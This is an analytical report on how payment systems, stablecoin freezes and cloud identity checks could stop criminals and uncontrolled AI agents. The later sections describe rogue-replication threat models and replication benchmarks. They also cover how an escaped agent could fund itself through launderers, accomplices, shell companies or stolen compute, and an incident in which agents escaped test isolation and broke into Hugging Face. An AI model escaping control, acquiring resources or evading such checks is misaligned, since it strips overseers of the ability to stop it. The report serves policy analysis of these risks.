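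Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, urged payment companies to stop serving shops that sold games with fictional depictions of rape and incest. In July 2025 Valve, which runs Steam, the largest shop for computer games, removed many adult titles and banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors or their banks. That month a smaller shop, Itch.io, hid thousands of adult games from its search results while it reviewed them.

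Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restriction, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that its payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule about damage to the brand. Both statements could be true because, as with Operation Choke Point, an acquirer may refuse a customer without being ordered to if it thinks serving that customer might bring a penalty.

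### The merchant's right to object

Critics say this process gives merchants too little chance to defend themselves. A merchant has a contract with its acquirer and usually none with the network, so Mastercard sends its questions to the acquirer. The acquirer must put a merchant on the MATCH list even if it only has "reason to believe" that one of the listed grounds applies. To be removed, a merchant has to ask an acquirer, typically the one that dropped it, and the acquirer has 30 days to reply.

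The networks answer that they are keeping crime out of a private system whose members have agreed to its rules. Visa says it also protects legal commerce. Mastercard forbids acquirers from using the MATCH list to collect debts. Speed also matters, because a counterfeiter could earn a lot of money during a year of litigation.

These answers work well when a brand owner has bought a fake watch and can prove that it is fake, but they are weaker for lawful goods. Mastercard's rules prohibit anything that, in its opinion, "damages or may damage" its goodwill or reputation, even if it is legal, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to allow all lawful purchases. Legality can also depend on location, and Visa requires a sale to be lawful in both the buyer's and the seller's locations, according to Nuvei's *Visa Integrity Risk Program*. Mastercard could give merchants a short deadline to reply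 before their acquirer drops them, but its discount for stopping sales within two business days encourages acquirers not to wait.

### When a cut-off works

The campaign against counterfeit software had several advantages that rarely occur together. Few acquirers would accept the sellers as clients. The sellers had to keep their websites open to strangers, so anyone could make a test purchase. The software company complained about each new account. And most customers wouldn't bother with a money transfer to buy a cheap copy of a program.

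The effect is weaker when one of these conditions is missing. Poker companies were just as visible, but their players would pay by whatever method worked, and the companies earned enough to keep hiring new processors. Pharmacies faced fewer complaints relative to their numbers, and more of them survived. The number of willing acquirers can also change. The Green Sheet, a trade publication, predicted that Visa's current programme would push some acquirers out of high-risk business and that their merchants would move to the remaining ones. That would leave sellers with fewer banks to turn to after the next complaint.

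Lawful companies are the easiest to cut off, because they trade under their own names and won't disguise their payments. Valve changed its rules within weeks of the campaign, while some counterfeiters were still switching banks after months of complaints. Pressure on card payments can therefore hurt a lawful but controversial business more than a criminal one.

Test orders also identify only sellers. An investigator can identify a counterfeiter's bank by ordering a watch, because the counterfeiter has to advertise. But an investigator can't place a test order with an uncontrolled AI agent that only buys things.

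## Enforcement on cryptocurrency and stablecoin payments

Some of the counterfeiters who lost their card accounts offered to take Bitcoin instead. A Bitcoin payment needs no acquirer or correspondent bank. It is an entry on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Anyone who has the secret key to an address on the ledger can sign a payment from it. The computers check the signature and the balance, but not who signed.

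In practice, most people who pay with crypto still depend on several firms. Suppose the furniture importer in Nairobi pays the manufacturer in Hanoi with a stablecoin, a crypto token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. The importer buys 20,000 tokens from an exchange, a firm that trades crypto for ordinary money, and sends them to the manufacturer. The manufacturer sells them for Vietnamese dong through another exchange. The two New York banks are no longer involved, but the exchanges and the stablecoin's issuer can each stop part of the transaction.

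### Who can stop a blockchain payment

A wallet is the software or service that controls a user's keys. In a "hosted" wallet, an exchange or another firm holds the keys and can refuse a payment much as a bank can. In an "unhosted" wallet, the owner holds the keys, and no firm has to approve what the owner signs.

| Gatekeeper | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Its own customers' purchases, sales and withdrawals | Payments between wallets elsewhere |
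| Hosted wallet provider | Payments from wallets whose keys it holds | Payments after the customer has withdrawn the tokens |
| Stablecoin issuer | Transfers of its own token from any wallet, if the token allows freezing | Transfers of Bitcoin or another issuer's token |
| Website in front of a protocol | Use of the protocol through that website | Use of the protocol by other means |

A protocol here is a program on a blockchain that can hold or exchange tokens without a firm taking custody of them. Some protocols have an administrator who can change the code or block users. Others run on code that nobody can change, even its developers. FATF's standards cover protocols that someone controls, but governments struggle to find that person. FATF (2026) reported in its July update on crypto rules that 132 of 142 jurisdictions had not identified any such protocol operating in their territory,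 and that only two had licensed or registered one.

A payment in Bitcoin between two unhosted wallets has no obvious gatekeeper. The recipient usually needs an exchange later to turn the Bitcoin into ordinary money, unless their suppliers also accept Bitcoin. FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) describes criminals who bought prohibited goods with stablecoins without ever cashing out, although it found little data on how common this is. Exchanges will lose influence if more sellers accept tokens, including from AI agents with their own wallets.

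Banning crypto firms doesn't solve this problem, because a ban closes the lawful exchanges, which check their customers, but leaves unhosted wallets working. In FATF's survey, 21 governments said they prohibited crypto firms completely.

### The travel rule

When a bank sends a transfer, it must include information about the payer and the recipient. FATF's "travel rule" extends this duty to crypto firms. If a customer of one exchange sends tokens to a customer of another, the first exchange must pass on identifying details about both people. It sends these details separately because the blockchain shows only addresses. Each exchange can then check the other's customer against sanctions lists, and investigators can later ask either exchange who was behind a payment.

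By FATF's latest count, 91 of the 109 jurisdictions that answered the question had passed travel-rule laws. That is 83 per cent, up from 73 per cent in 2025, partly because fewer jurisdictions answered. The number with laws rose only from 85 to 91, or 78 per cent of the number that answered in 2025. FATF's whole network has 205 jurisdictions, although some of those without a travel rule ban crypto firms instead.

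Enforcement is further behind, with 55 of the 91 jurisdictions that have travel rule laws yet to issue any findings or take any action against a firm over the rule. Governments reported these figures themselves. FATF's assessors had found that only 43 of 149 jurisdictions met or mostly met its broader requirement for preventive measures at crypto firms, which includes the travel rule. Some of those assessments are several years old, so compliance is probably better now.

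The furniture payment shows why gaps in travel-rule laws matter. Kenya told FATF that its law was still in progress, and Vietnam said it had none. An exchange in a stricter country could refuse to deal with exchanges in Kenya or Vietnam, but a customer can look for another exchange that will deal with them.

The rule also works poorly when one side uses an unhosted wallet, because there is no second firm to receive the information. Since 30 December 2024, the European Union has required crypto firms to collect details about these transfers too. If a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from an unhosted wallet that they say is theirs, the firm must check that they control it. This check identifies the first owner outside the exchange, but not whoever receives the tokens next.

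Lawful customers give up more privacy than they would at a bank. Anyone who learns which address belongs to a customer can look up its balance and past payments on the public ledger. In May 2025 the American exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support staff to steal data on almost 70,000 customers.

### Freezing stablecoins

A stablecoin issuer can stop a payment between two unhosted wallets even if it has never dealt with either owner. The tokens are balances in a program that the issuer controls. The program usually has a list of blocked addresses. Once the issuer adds an address, its owner still has the key but can't move the tokens. Some issuers can also destroy frozen tokens and create replacements for a victim or a government.

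The largest published figures come from Tether, which issues USDT, the biggest stablecoin. *Tether Freezes $344M USDT in Coordination with U.S. Law Enforcement* reports that in April 2026 the company froze $344 million at two addresses after American authorities sent it information. Tether said it had now frozen more than $4.4 billion in total, including more than $2.1 billion in cooperation with American authorities. According to ForkLog, the analytics firm Elliptic counted about 5,700 wallets that issuers, mainly Tether and its American rival Circle, had blacklisted by the end of 2025.

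Tether is based in El Salvador, but it has good reason to cooperate with the US government because it keeps much of its reserves in US government debt. It therefore depends on the American financial system much as a foreign bank with dollar accounts does. When the Nairobi importer switches from bank transfers to USDT, the US government can influence the payment through Tether instead of through the correspondent banks.

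Freezing is useful because it is fast, but speed also makes mistakes more likely. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* explains that Tether often freezes wallets at the request of police before formal proceedings begin. Tether can also freeze wallets based on its own analysis, which may flag an address because of its proximity to criminal payments. A shop that innocently accepted stolen tokens could lose access to its money. Most holders bought their tokens from someone other than Tether, so they may have no contract with the company, like a merchant challenging Mastercard.

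Criminals have tried to replace stablecoins that issuers can freeze. American authorities say Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate, laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, including money from online scams and North Korean thefts. FATF reports that Huione launched its own dollar stablecoin, and advertised it as immune to freezing, after another company froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the group.

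Such a token removes the issuer as a gatekeeper, but other people must still be willing to accept it. Its holders have to trust Huione to redeem it for dollars, and in October 2025 the US Treasury cut Huione off from American correspondent banking. Bitcoin doesn't depend on an issuer's promise, but its price can fall sharply while someone is holding it. Both options have drawbacks, so we expect many criminals to keep using USDT and accept the risk of a freeze.

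### American and European rules for issuers

In the United States, the GENIUS Act of 18 July 2025 requires issuers of payment stablecoins to be able to freeze their tokens. The requirement covers tokens in unhosted wallets and tokens held by people who have no relationship with the issuer, according to Mondaq's *The GENIUS Act And Financial Crimes Compliance*. Issuers must certify each year that they comply with anti-money-laundering and sanctions rules, and an executive who knowingly signs a false certificate can face criminal penalties.

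The Act requires issuers to obey "lawful orders" from courts and federal agencies to freeze, seize or destroy tokens. An order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision and be open to review or appeal. These requirements give holders more protection than they would have if the police made an informal request, but may not help them if an issuer freezes their tokens voluntarily.

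On 21 October 2026 the OCC, the national-bank regulator, completed the main licensing rule for the issuers it supervises but left anti-money-laundering and sanctions duties to a separate rule, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule*. From 18 January 2027 it will be illegal to issue a payment stablecoin in the United States without authorisation. From 18 July 2028 exchanges and other crypto firms will not be allowed to deal in stablecoins that don't comply, according to Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers* (2026).

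FinCEN and OFAC (2026) proposed the separate rule in April. It would require issuers to keep the technical ability to block, freeze and reject transactions, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*. Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) adds that the duties would extend to the secondary market, where people trade tokens without dealing with the issuer.

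The rule was still a proposal on 5 November, according to Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026). It would take effect 12 months after the final version appears (Mondaq's *Implementing the GENIUS Act*), so the detailed duties are unlikely to begin until almost a year after licensing does. Existing sanctions law and the Act itself will apply in the meantime.

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has covered stablecoins since 30 June 2024. Only an authorised bank or electronic-money institution may issue a token tied to a single currency, and it must redeem the token at face value whenever a holder asks. Unlike the GENIUS Act, MiCA doesn't explicitly require issuers to be technically able to freeze tokens. But European issuers must follow EU sanctions and anti-money-laundering law, which is difficult if they can't block a transfer. MiCA's licensing rules for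 exchanges took effect on 30 December 2024, and the last transition period for existing firms ended on 1 July 2026.

Tether did not obtain authorisation under MiCA. Coinbase and Binance, two of the largest exchanges, stopped offering USDT trading to European customers by the end of March 2025. MiCA thus closed the easiest way for Europeans to buy USDT, but they could still hold it in unhosted wallets and pay one another with it. The American ban on dealing in non-compliant stablecoins may have a similar effect.

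### Sanctions on Tornado Cash

The best evidence on code without an owner comes from Tornado Cash, a protocol on the Ethereum blockchain. It pools users' deposits so that observers can't easily match withdrawals to deposits. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change its main programs. On 8 August 2022 OFAC put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, alleging that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion. That included at least $455 million stolen for North Korea, according to Ledger Insights' *NY Fed paper*.

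The $7 billion was nearly all the money that had passed through Tornado Cash. Elliptic estimated that about $1.5 billion of it was the proceeds of crime. People also had lawful reasons to use the protocol to keep their payments private, since anyone can see the payments from a known Ethereum address. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, said he had used it to donate to Ukraine.

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used data from January 2020 to December 2023 to compare activity before and after the sanctions.

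| Weekly average | Before sanctions | After sanctions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New addresses receiving withdrawals | 439 | 163 | −63% |

The sanctions probably caused most of the decline in activity, because it dropped so suddenly after the announcement. However, crypto prices also fell in 2022, and the study has no unsanctioned protocol for comparison. Nobody could remove the program, but its main websites went offline and some exchanges blocked payments linked to it. These restrictions by ordinary gatekeepers probably caused much of the decline.

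The fall in use doesn't show that criminals left, because Brownworth and colleagues couldn't identify users. Those who left may have been people with lawful reasons for using Tornado Cash, who had the most to fear from breaking sanctions. In March 2024 Elliptic reported that North Korean hackers had used Tornado Cash to move more than $12 million stolen from an exchange. The protocol also kept enough money to remain useful. On average, its three smaller pools together held about 2,400 more ether, Ethereum's currency, than before the sanctions, while the largest held about 4,300 less.

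On Ethereum, specialists called builders usually assemble transactions into batches called blocks, and proposers choose which block to add to the ledger. Twelve builders made about 79 per cent of the blocks in the study. If all twelve had excluded Tornado Cash transactions, its users would have had trouble getting their payments processed.

At first several large block builders kept including Tornado Cash payments. On 17 August 2023 a federal court upheld the sanctions, and by the end of that month builders responsible for 89 per cent of blocks had stopped. After that, nearly all the Tornado Cash payments that the major builders processed went through Titan Builder, which had made 10.6 per cent of Ethereum's blocks since it started in February. The two largest proposers continued to accept blocks with these payments, while some other proposers avoided them throughout.

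One willing builder was enough to keep the protocol working. If a builder makes one block in ten and Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, a user waits about two minutes on average for that builder's next block. The user would hardly notice the delay, whereas a merchant refused by nine acquirers out of ten might spend weeks finding the tenth. Under the cheapest-route rule, automatic switching gives the offender a strong advantage. But the service would have become much less reliable if Titan had also refused, so the system was less resistant to pressure than one might expect from its thousands of computers.

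Brownworth and colleagues think that the remaining firms acted on principle, because blocks containing Tornado Cash payments earned up to 23 per cent less in priority fees. The lower fees are weak evidence of motive, because builders may have added these payments to blocks with spare room, where even a small fee was extra income. Many firms outside the United States may also have believed, perhaps correctly, that the sanctions didn't bind them.

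On 26 November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against the Treasury in a case brought by six Tornado Cash users. OFAC's powers cover property, and the judges held that code no one can own, control or withhold from others isn't property. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025. Brownworth and colleagues' data end too early to show whether the users it had lost came back.

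The ruling left the government free to pursue people. In May 2024 a Dutch court had already sentenced one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 an American jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. Zittrain had expected this kind of pressure on software developers. Prosecuting developers may deter others from writing such programs, but it can't stop the ones already running.

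### Estimates of criminal use

Most estimates of crypto crime come from firms that sell blockchain analysis to police, regulators and exchanges. These firms label addresses that they believe criminals control and add up what the addresses receive. Chainalysis, an American firm, estimated that illicit transactions came to $154 billion in 2025, a figure repeated in *FATF Warns* (2026), an online summary of FATF's stablecoin report. Stablecoins accounted for 84 per cent of the total, according to The Asset, or about $129 billion. TRM Labs, a competitor, put the stablecoin figure at $141 billion.

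The firms can see every payment on the ledger, which makes their figures better than the guesses about criminal cash described earlier. But they still have to decide who owns an address and what counts as crime. Chainalysis attributed much of the 2025 increase to parties under sanctions. A Russian importer's payment for machine parts can therefore count in full, just as stolen money does. The figures mostly omit proceeds from drugs sold for cash, because nothing on the ledger distinguishes them when a dealer later buys crypto.

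The totals also change as the firms label more addresses. Chainalysis first estimated $24.2 billion for 2023 and raised that to $46.1 billion a year later. Its first estimate for all crypto crime in 2024 was $40.9 billion. But according to Comsure's *FATF urges more decisive global action to address illicit finance risks*, FATF cited an estimate of about $51 billion for fraud and scams alone that year.

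High crime totals may help the firms sell to the police, but the firms also have a commercial interest in low ones, because exchanges would rather hear that crime is a small share of trading. Chainalysis puts that share below 1 per cent. A bigger problem is that outsiders can't fully check the labels, which the firms treat as trade secrets. FATF also found that the firms classify activity differently, so their results are hard to compare.

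Ransomware payments are easier to measure because victims know what they paid. Chainalysis estimated that payments to ransomware gangs fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to $814 million in 2024. FinCEN, using reports from banks and other financial firms, found that they fell from $1.1 billion to $734 million. Both sources show a drop of about a third, which makes the trend fairly credible even though some victims never report.

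Issuers freeze little compared with these flows. Tether has frozen $4.4 billion in total, which equals about 3 per cent of TRM's estimate for 2025 alone. The comparison is rough because the same token can pass through several criminal addresses and be counted each time, but it suggests that freezing, like confiscation by the police, reaches only a small part of the money.

### Tracing and recovering stolen crypto

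Investigators can trace cryptocurrency without asking a bank in each country for its records. But they may see stolen money move and be unable to stop it, because no one can reverse a completed Bitcoin or Ethereum payment the way a bank can reverse a card payment.

In February 2025, hackers stole $1.46 billion, mostly in ether, from the exchange Bybit, the largest theft on record. Within five days the FBI had publicly blamed North Korea. Less than two weeks after the theft, Bybit's chief executive said that 77 per cent of the money was still traceable but only 3 per cent had been frozen. By June, 3.8 per cent, or about $55 million, had been recovered, according to Comsure. Investigators had to persuade exchanges and other firms to act before the thieves moved the money again, which they could do at any hour without anyone's permission.

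The public record is more useful when investigators have time. In August 2016 a hacker stole almost 120,000 bitcoins from the exchange Bitfinex. More than five years later, American agents traced the money to Ilya Lichtenstein and his wife, Heather Morgan, partly through exchange accounts in their own names. They searched Lichtenstein's online storage under a warrant, found a file containing the keys, and seized about 94,000 of the bitcoins.

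## What an uncontrolled AI agent would need to buy

Tracing the Bitfinex money led investigators to a married couple they could arrest. Tracing an uncontrolled AI agent's payments might lead them only to a rented server. But the server's owner would expect rent, so the agent's suppliers could act as gatekeepers even when no person controls it.

An agent consists of a model, which decides what to do next, and a program that carries out those decisions. It can pay an AI company each time it uses the company's model, but then the company can watch what the agent does and cut it off. Or it can run its own copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. It then needs no further permission from the developer, but it needs powerful processors to run the model. It would lose some ability this way, though perhaps not much. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models,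 found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

| What the agent needs | Who supplies it | What they usually ask for | How the agent could avoid buying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Cloud companies and their resellers | An account and a payment card, sometimes proof of identity | Theft, or a supporter who rents or lends machines |
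| Access to a model | AI companies and their resellers | An account and a card, though a few accept crypto | An open-weight model or a stolen login |
| Hosting and domain names | Hosting companies and registrars | Contact details and payment | Free services or somebody else's website |
| Accounts | Email services, freelance platforms, exchanges, banks | Anything from a phone number to a passport | Borrowed, rented or stolen accounts |
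| Human labour | Freelancers and hiring platforms | Payment | Volunteers, or people the agent deceives |
| Income | Customers and the platforms that pay sellers | Usually a verified account to pay into | Gifts or theft |

A human accomplice could make most of these purchases unnecessary, as the Americans who lent their names to North Korean programmers did. The agent could also hire one. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point to RentAHuman, a platform where agents can already pay people to do tasks in the physical world. Someone hired this way might collect a parcel or sign a lease without knowing much about the client.

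An agent stops running if its hosting company closes its account, however much money the agent has, which is why Qu and colleagues call the hosting account a "choke point". To survive a closure, the agent would have to set up copies elsewhere faster than people shut them down.

### Tests of whether models can obtain resources

In November 2024 METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. In its scenario, a model escapes its developer's control through theft, a leak or an open release. Copies of it then earn money, obtain processors and run more copies. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. It estimated that agents with 5 per cent of the market for business email scams, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier, would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It thought they could obtain processors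 by using shell companies to get past basic identity checks, or by buying ordinary gaming processors.

This was an argument about what capable agents could do, not a test of existing ones, and METR did not make the scenario a priority. But its point about shell companies fits what Findley and colleagues found when they emailed thousands of firms that set up companies.

In 2025 AISI's *RepliBench* tested many of the separate skills an agent would need. Its 20 types of task covered four abilities: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), obtaining money or computing power, copying the model to new machines, and keeping it running there. AISI used simulated companies where it could, so no model opened a real bank account. The best model was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 types. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the number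 fell to nine.

Models were good at using cloud companies' websites and handling crypto payments, but they failed completely at a simulated identity check. AISI concluded that models would have great difficulty getting into the traditional financial system without human help. It also expected the result to become outdated quickly, because better image generators had appeared since the test.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers 11 of the 20 types and shows that scores rose. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worst at copying themselves to new machines and staying there. AISI still thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

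The research published in 2026 adds little about buying things. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), again describes identity checks as particularly difficult for models, but it appears to rely on the RepliBench results. AISI's blog listed no newer replication results by late October. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports tests in which agents copied themselves to machines they had broken into, so they didn't need to buy anything.

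Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the two relevant studies had conflicting results. The rating reflects the quality of the evidence, not a low estimate of the risk, and covers only systems released up to mid-2025. The researchers also note that realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly. For example, a researcher can't release an agent with a real wallet to test whether anyone can stop it.

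The claim that identity checks stop AI agents rests mainly on old tests of weaker models. Even if the best current models still fail these checks, an agent needs only one person willing to pass them on its behalf.

### Conway's Automaton and x402

In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen attracted attention with Conway, a project meant to let agents pay for themselves. Its agent template, the Automaton, is free and comes with a crypto wallet. The program looks for work and checks its balance at set intervals. According to Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, it spends less when the balance runs low and stops at zero.

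The Automaton buys what it needs with stablecoins through x402, a payment standard that Coinbase started and the Linux Foundation now oversees, according to Splunk's *The Agent Economy*. The name comes from the web status code "402 Payment Required". When an agent asks a server for an hour of computing, for example, the server replies with that code, a price, a currency and a payment address. The agent pays, then repeats its request with proof of payment, and the server provides the hour. The seller has to know that the money arrived, but x402 doesn't require the seller to know who sent it.

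An ordinary cloud company would still require an account. Conway Cloud, the project's own marketplace, sells servers and model access without requiring an account, an identity check or human registration. A few other firms have removed some of the obstacles. Qu and colleagues name two services, OpenRouter and AI/ML API, that accept crypto for model access. Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, supports x402 payments for tools and content, but Bankless notes that selling computing to anonymous agents is a different problem.

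Conway Cloud doesn't check its buyers' identities, but it is still a potential gatekeeper. Its operator must own the servers or rent them from a company that knows the operator as a customer. A government could order the operator to check its buyers, or pressure its suppliers. The issuer of the stablecoin can also freeze the agent's wallet. An agent that relied entirely on Conway Cloud might be easier to stop than one with borrowed accounts at three ordinary cloud companies.

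Some people in the crypto industry dislike the idea, including the Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin, who objected to agents that "lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI" and said Ethereum should provide guardrails instead. A few months earlier, the Atlanta Fed (2025), one of the regional Federal Reserve banks, had been enthusiastic about x402 but warned that wallets would need protection against runaway charges and that regulators would have to watch the security of payments by agents.

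### What agents have earned

Most of the public claims are about what agents can buy, not whether they make a profit. TBPN Digest (2026) relays Wen's claim that an agent with a wallet can rent computers, launch apps, buy domain names and pay for its own model without a person approving each step. Bankless wrote that it was "yet to be verified" whether Conway Cloud could deliver at any meaningful scale.

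Payment totals can also mislead. The marketplace Agent.market said at its launch in April 2026 that 69,000 bots had made 165 million transactions worth $50 million, according to *Trust Without Trusting* (2026). That is about 30 cents per transaction and $725 per bot. These figures leave out what the bots spent to earn this money, how much of it they passed to one another, and how many had an owner paying their bills.

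The evidence of agents failing is more concrete. The website build or die runs agents on a deposit and lists those that have stopped in *The Graveyard*, which has 66 entries. Some agents ran out of money, and users shut down others. One lasted 653 cycles and had just added a pop-up asking visitors to subscribe to its emails. Another only wrote the date to a file and read it back, so not every entry was a serious attempt to earn a living. The list omits agents that are still running, so it can't be used to calculate a survival rate.

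Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* describes a Japanese project that gave six agents $600 each and no further instructions. Five failed, and one was still running after five months. This is a second-hand account of a very small experiment without peer review, but it is at least the right kind of test.

Qu and colleagues cite a developer who said his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that its maker says costs about $1 an hour to run. Running it continuously would cost about $168 a week, which $200 would just cover. But the two figures come from different systems, and both come from people promoting their own work. On a 2025 test based on real freelance projects, one of the leading agents successfully completed only 2.5 per cent. Newer models would probably do better,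 but nobody appears to have published audited accounts of an agent that covered its own costs for long without human help.

### A break-even test

For Qu and colleagues, an agent funds itself if its expected revenue at least covers its costs, which include model use, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Enforcement through payments can change both sides of that comparison. It makes it more expensive to move money, and it forces the agent to buy from sellers that ask no questions, which can charge extra. The agent then breaks even if

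*R × (1 − f) ≥ C × (1 + s)*

where *R* is its revenue per processor-hour, *f* is the share it loses in moving the money, *C* is the normal cost of the hour, and *s* is the sellers' surcharge.

As an invented example, suppose an agent earns $3 per processor-hour and its normal cost is $2.

| Fee for moving money | Sellers' surcharge | Revenue kept | Cost | Result per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $3.00 | $2.00 | +$1.00 |
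| None | 15% | $3.00 | $2.30 | +$0.70 |
| 20% | 15% | $2.40 | $2.30 | +$0.10 |
| 30% | None | $2.10 | $2.00 | +$0.10 |
| 30% | 15% | $2.10 | $2.30 | −$0.20 |

With the surcharge, the agent can cover its costs if the laundering fee is below about 23 per cent. Launderers have reportedly charged criminals 5 to 15 per cent, so an agent with these margins could probably afford a launderer.

Even if the agent survives payment enforcement, it could grow much more slowly. Suppose it must save a month's costs before it starts a copy. Without enforcement, it needs $1,440 and earns a profit of $1 an hour, so it can start a copy every 60 days. With the 20 per cent fee and the surcharge, it needs $1,656 and earns 10 cents an hour, so saving for a copy takes almost two years. If investigators shut down the average copy after a year, the population grows without payment enforcement but dies out with it.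 Payment enforcement and server shutdowns can therefore stop the agent from spreading when used together, even if neither is enough alone.

Lawful agents could also undercut the uncontrolled agent. They pay neither the fee nor the surcharge, so they could push the price of the same work down towards $2. An uncontrolled agent that loses 20 per cent in moving its money needs almost $2.90 to break even. It would then have to find work that lawful agents refuse, which probably means crime. METR's scenario assumed from the start that agents would have criminal income, and the margins on fraud could be far higher than a dollar an hour.

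Gifts can postpone an agent's need to earn income for a long time. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in Bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social-media account and crypto wallet. Truth Terminal wasn't an uncontrolled agent, because its human creator stayed involved. But at $2.30 an hour, $50,000 would pay for one processor for about two and a half years.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

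A government could try to raise the surcharge by making ordinary cloud companies identify their customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the United States do this for large users of computing power. Providers would keep records on customers above a threshold and report high-risk ones to the government. The threshold would change over time to keep covering the most advanced models without burdening everyone else.

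The US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule on 29 January 2024 that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. Cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers' transactions that could result in training a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that a company couldn't escape this duty by deliberately ignoring signs of such a transaction.

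The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy of the text. The proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump revoked one, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, in January 2025. The other, from January 2021, directs the Commerce Secretary to propose identity checks for cloud customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency responsible for the proposal, lists that order among the authorities for its work.

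Neither proposal was designed for uncontrolled agents. Egan and Heim focused on the development of the most advanced models, and the Commerce Department mainly on foreign hackers who misuse American cloud services. Running an existing model takes far less computing power than training one, so an agent that rented a few processors would probably fall below Egan and Heim's threshold. It also wouldn't trigger the Commerce Department's reporting duty, which applied only to training. The department's identity check would be more useful because it didn't depend on how much computing a customer bought. But it covered only foreign customers, so an agent with an American accomplice could avoid it.

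The cheapest-route rule limits what a check in one country can achieve. If every American cloud company turned the agent away, the agent would pay whatever surcharge the remaining sellers asked. In the example above, a 15 per cent surcharge alone still leaves it a profit of 70 cents an hour. But those sellers may have few processors. Even if one agent could easily find enough, 10,000 copies might not, or might drive up the price for one another. Identity checks on cloud customers could therefore be better at limiting the number of uncontrolled agents than at preventing the first one.

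### Agents that buy nothing

All of these checks would have missed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because the AI agents behind it made no payment that a bank, card network or stablecoin issuer could have refused. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says its models got around controls meant to isolate them during cybersecurity tests, then broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's longer technical report says the agents used logins that other people had left exposed on the internet and ran code in a cloud container belonging to another company's customer.

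The agents didn't have to pay for their models either, because those ran on OpenAI's computers. This also meant OpenAI could stop them. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended, and by 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model mainly responsible.

Other agents could take computing power from their own developers, without attacking anyone outside or paying a supplier. The podcaster Robert Wiblin discusses a 2026 METR report on whether an agent inside an AI company might start unauthorised runs. He thinks its motive could be simple, since companies train models to pursue assigned tasks very aggressively.

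In the break-even test, an agent that stole all its computing power would have no costs, so it could survive almost any fee for moving money. But a customer whose account is running the agent's software may get an unexpected bill and have reason to complain, which a cloud company that receives its rent does not. Kraakman thought the law should enlist gatekeepers where they lacked a private reason to act, and theft victims already have a private reason to act.

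## Credentials and spending limits for AI agents

A cloud company usually can't tell whether a paying customer is a person or a program. Payment firms and standards bodies are now designing checks, called "know your agent" (KYA), that tie an AI agent to a verified person or firm and to a statement of what the agent may do. These checks are mainly meant to let lawful agents shop safely, and they may or may not also be able to keep out uncontrolled agents.

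### One purchase, step by step

One of the most detailed public designs is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025. It relies on mandates, which are signed, machine-readable records of what an agent may buy, from whom and up to what amount. Version 0.2 added payments an agent can make while its user is absent. Google released it on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*.

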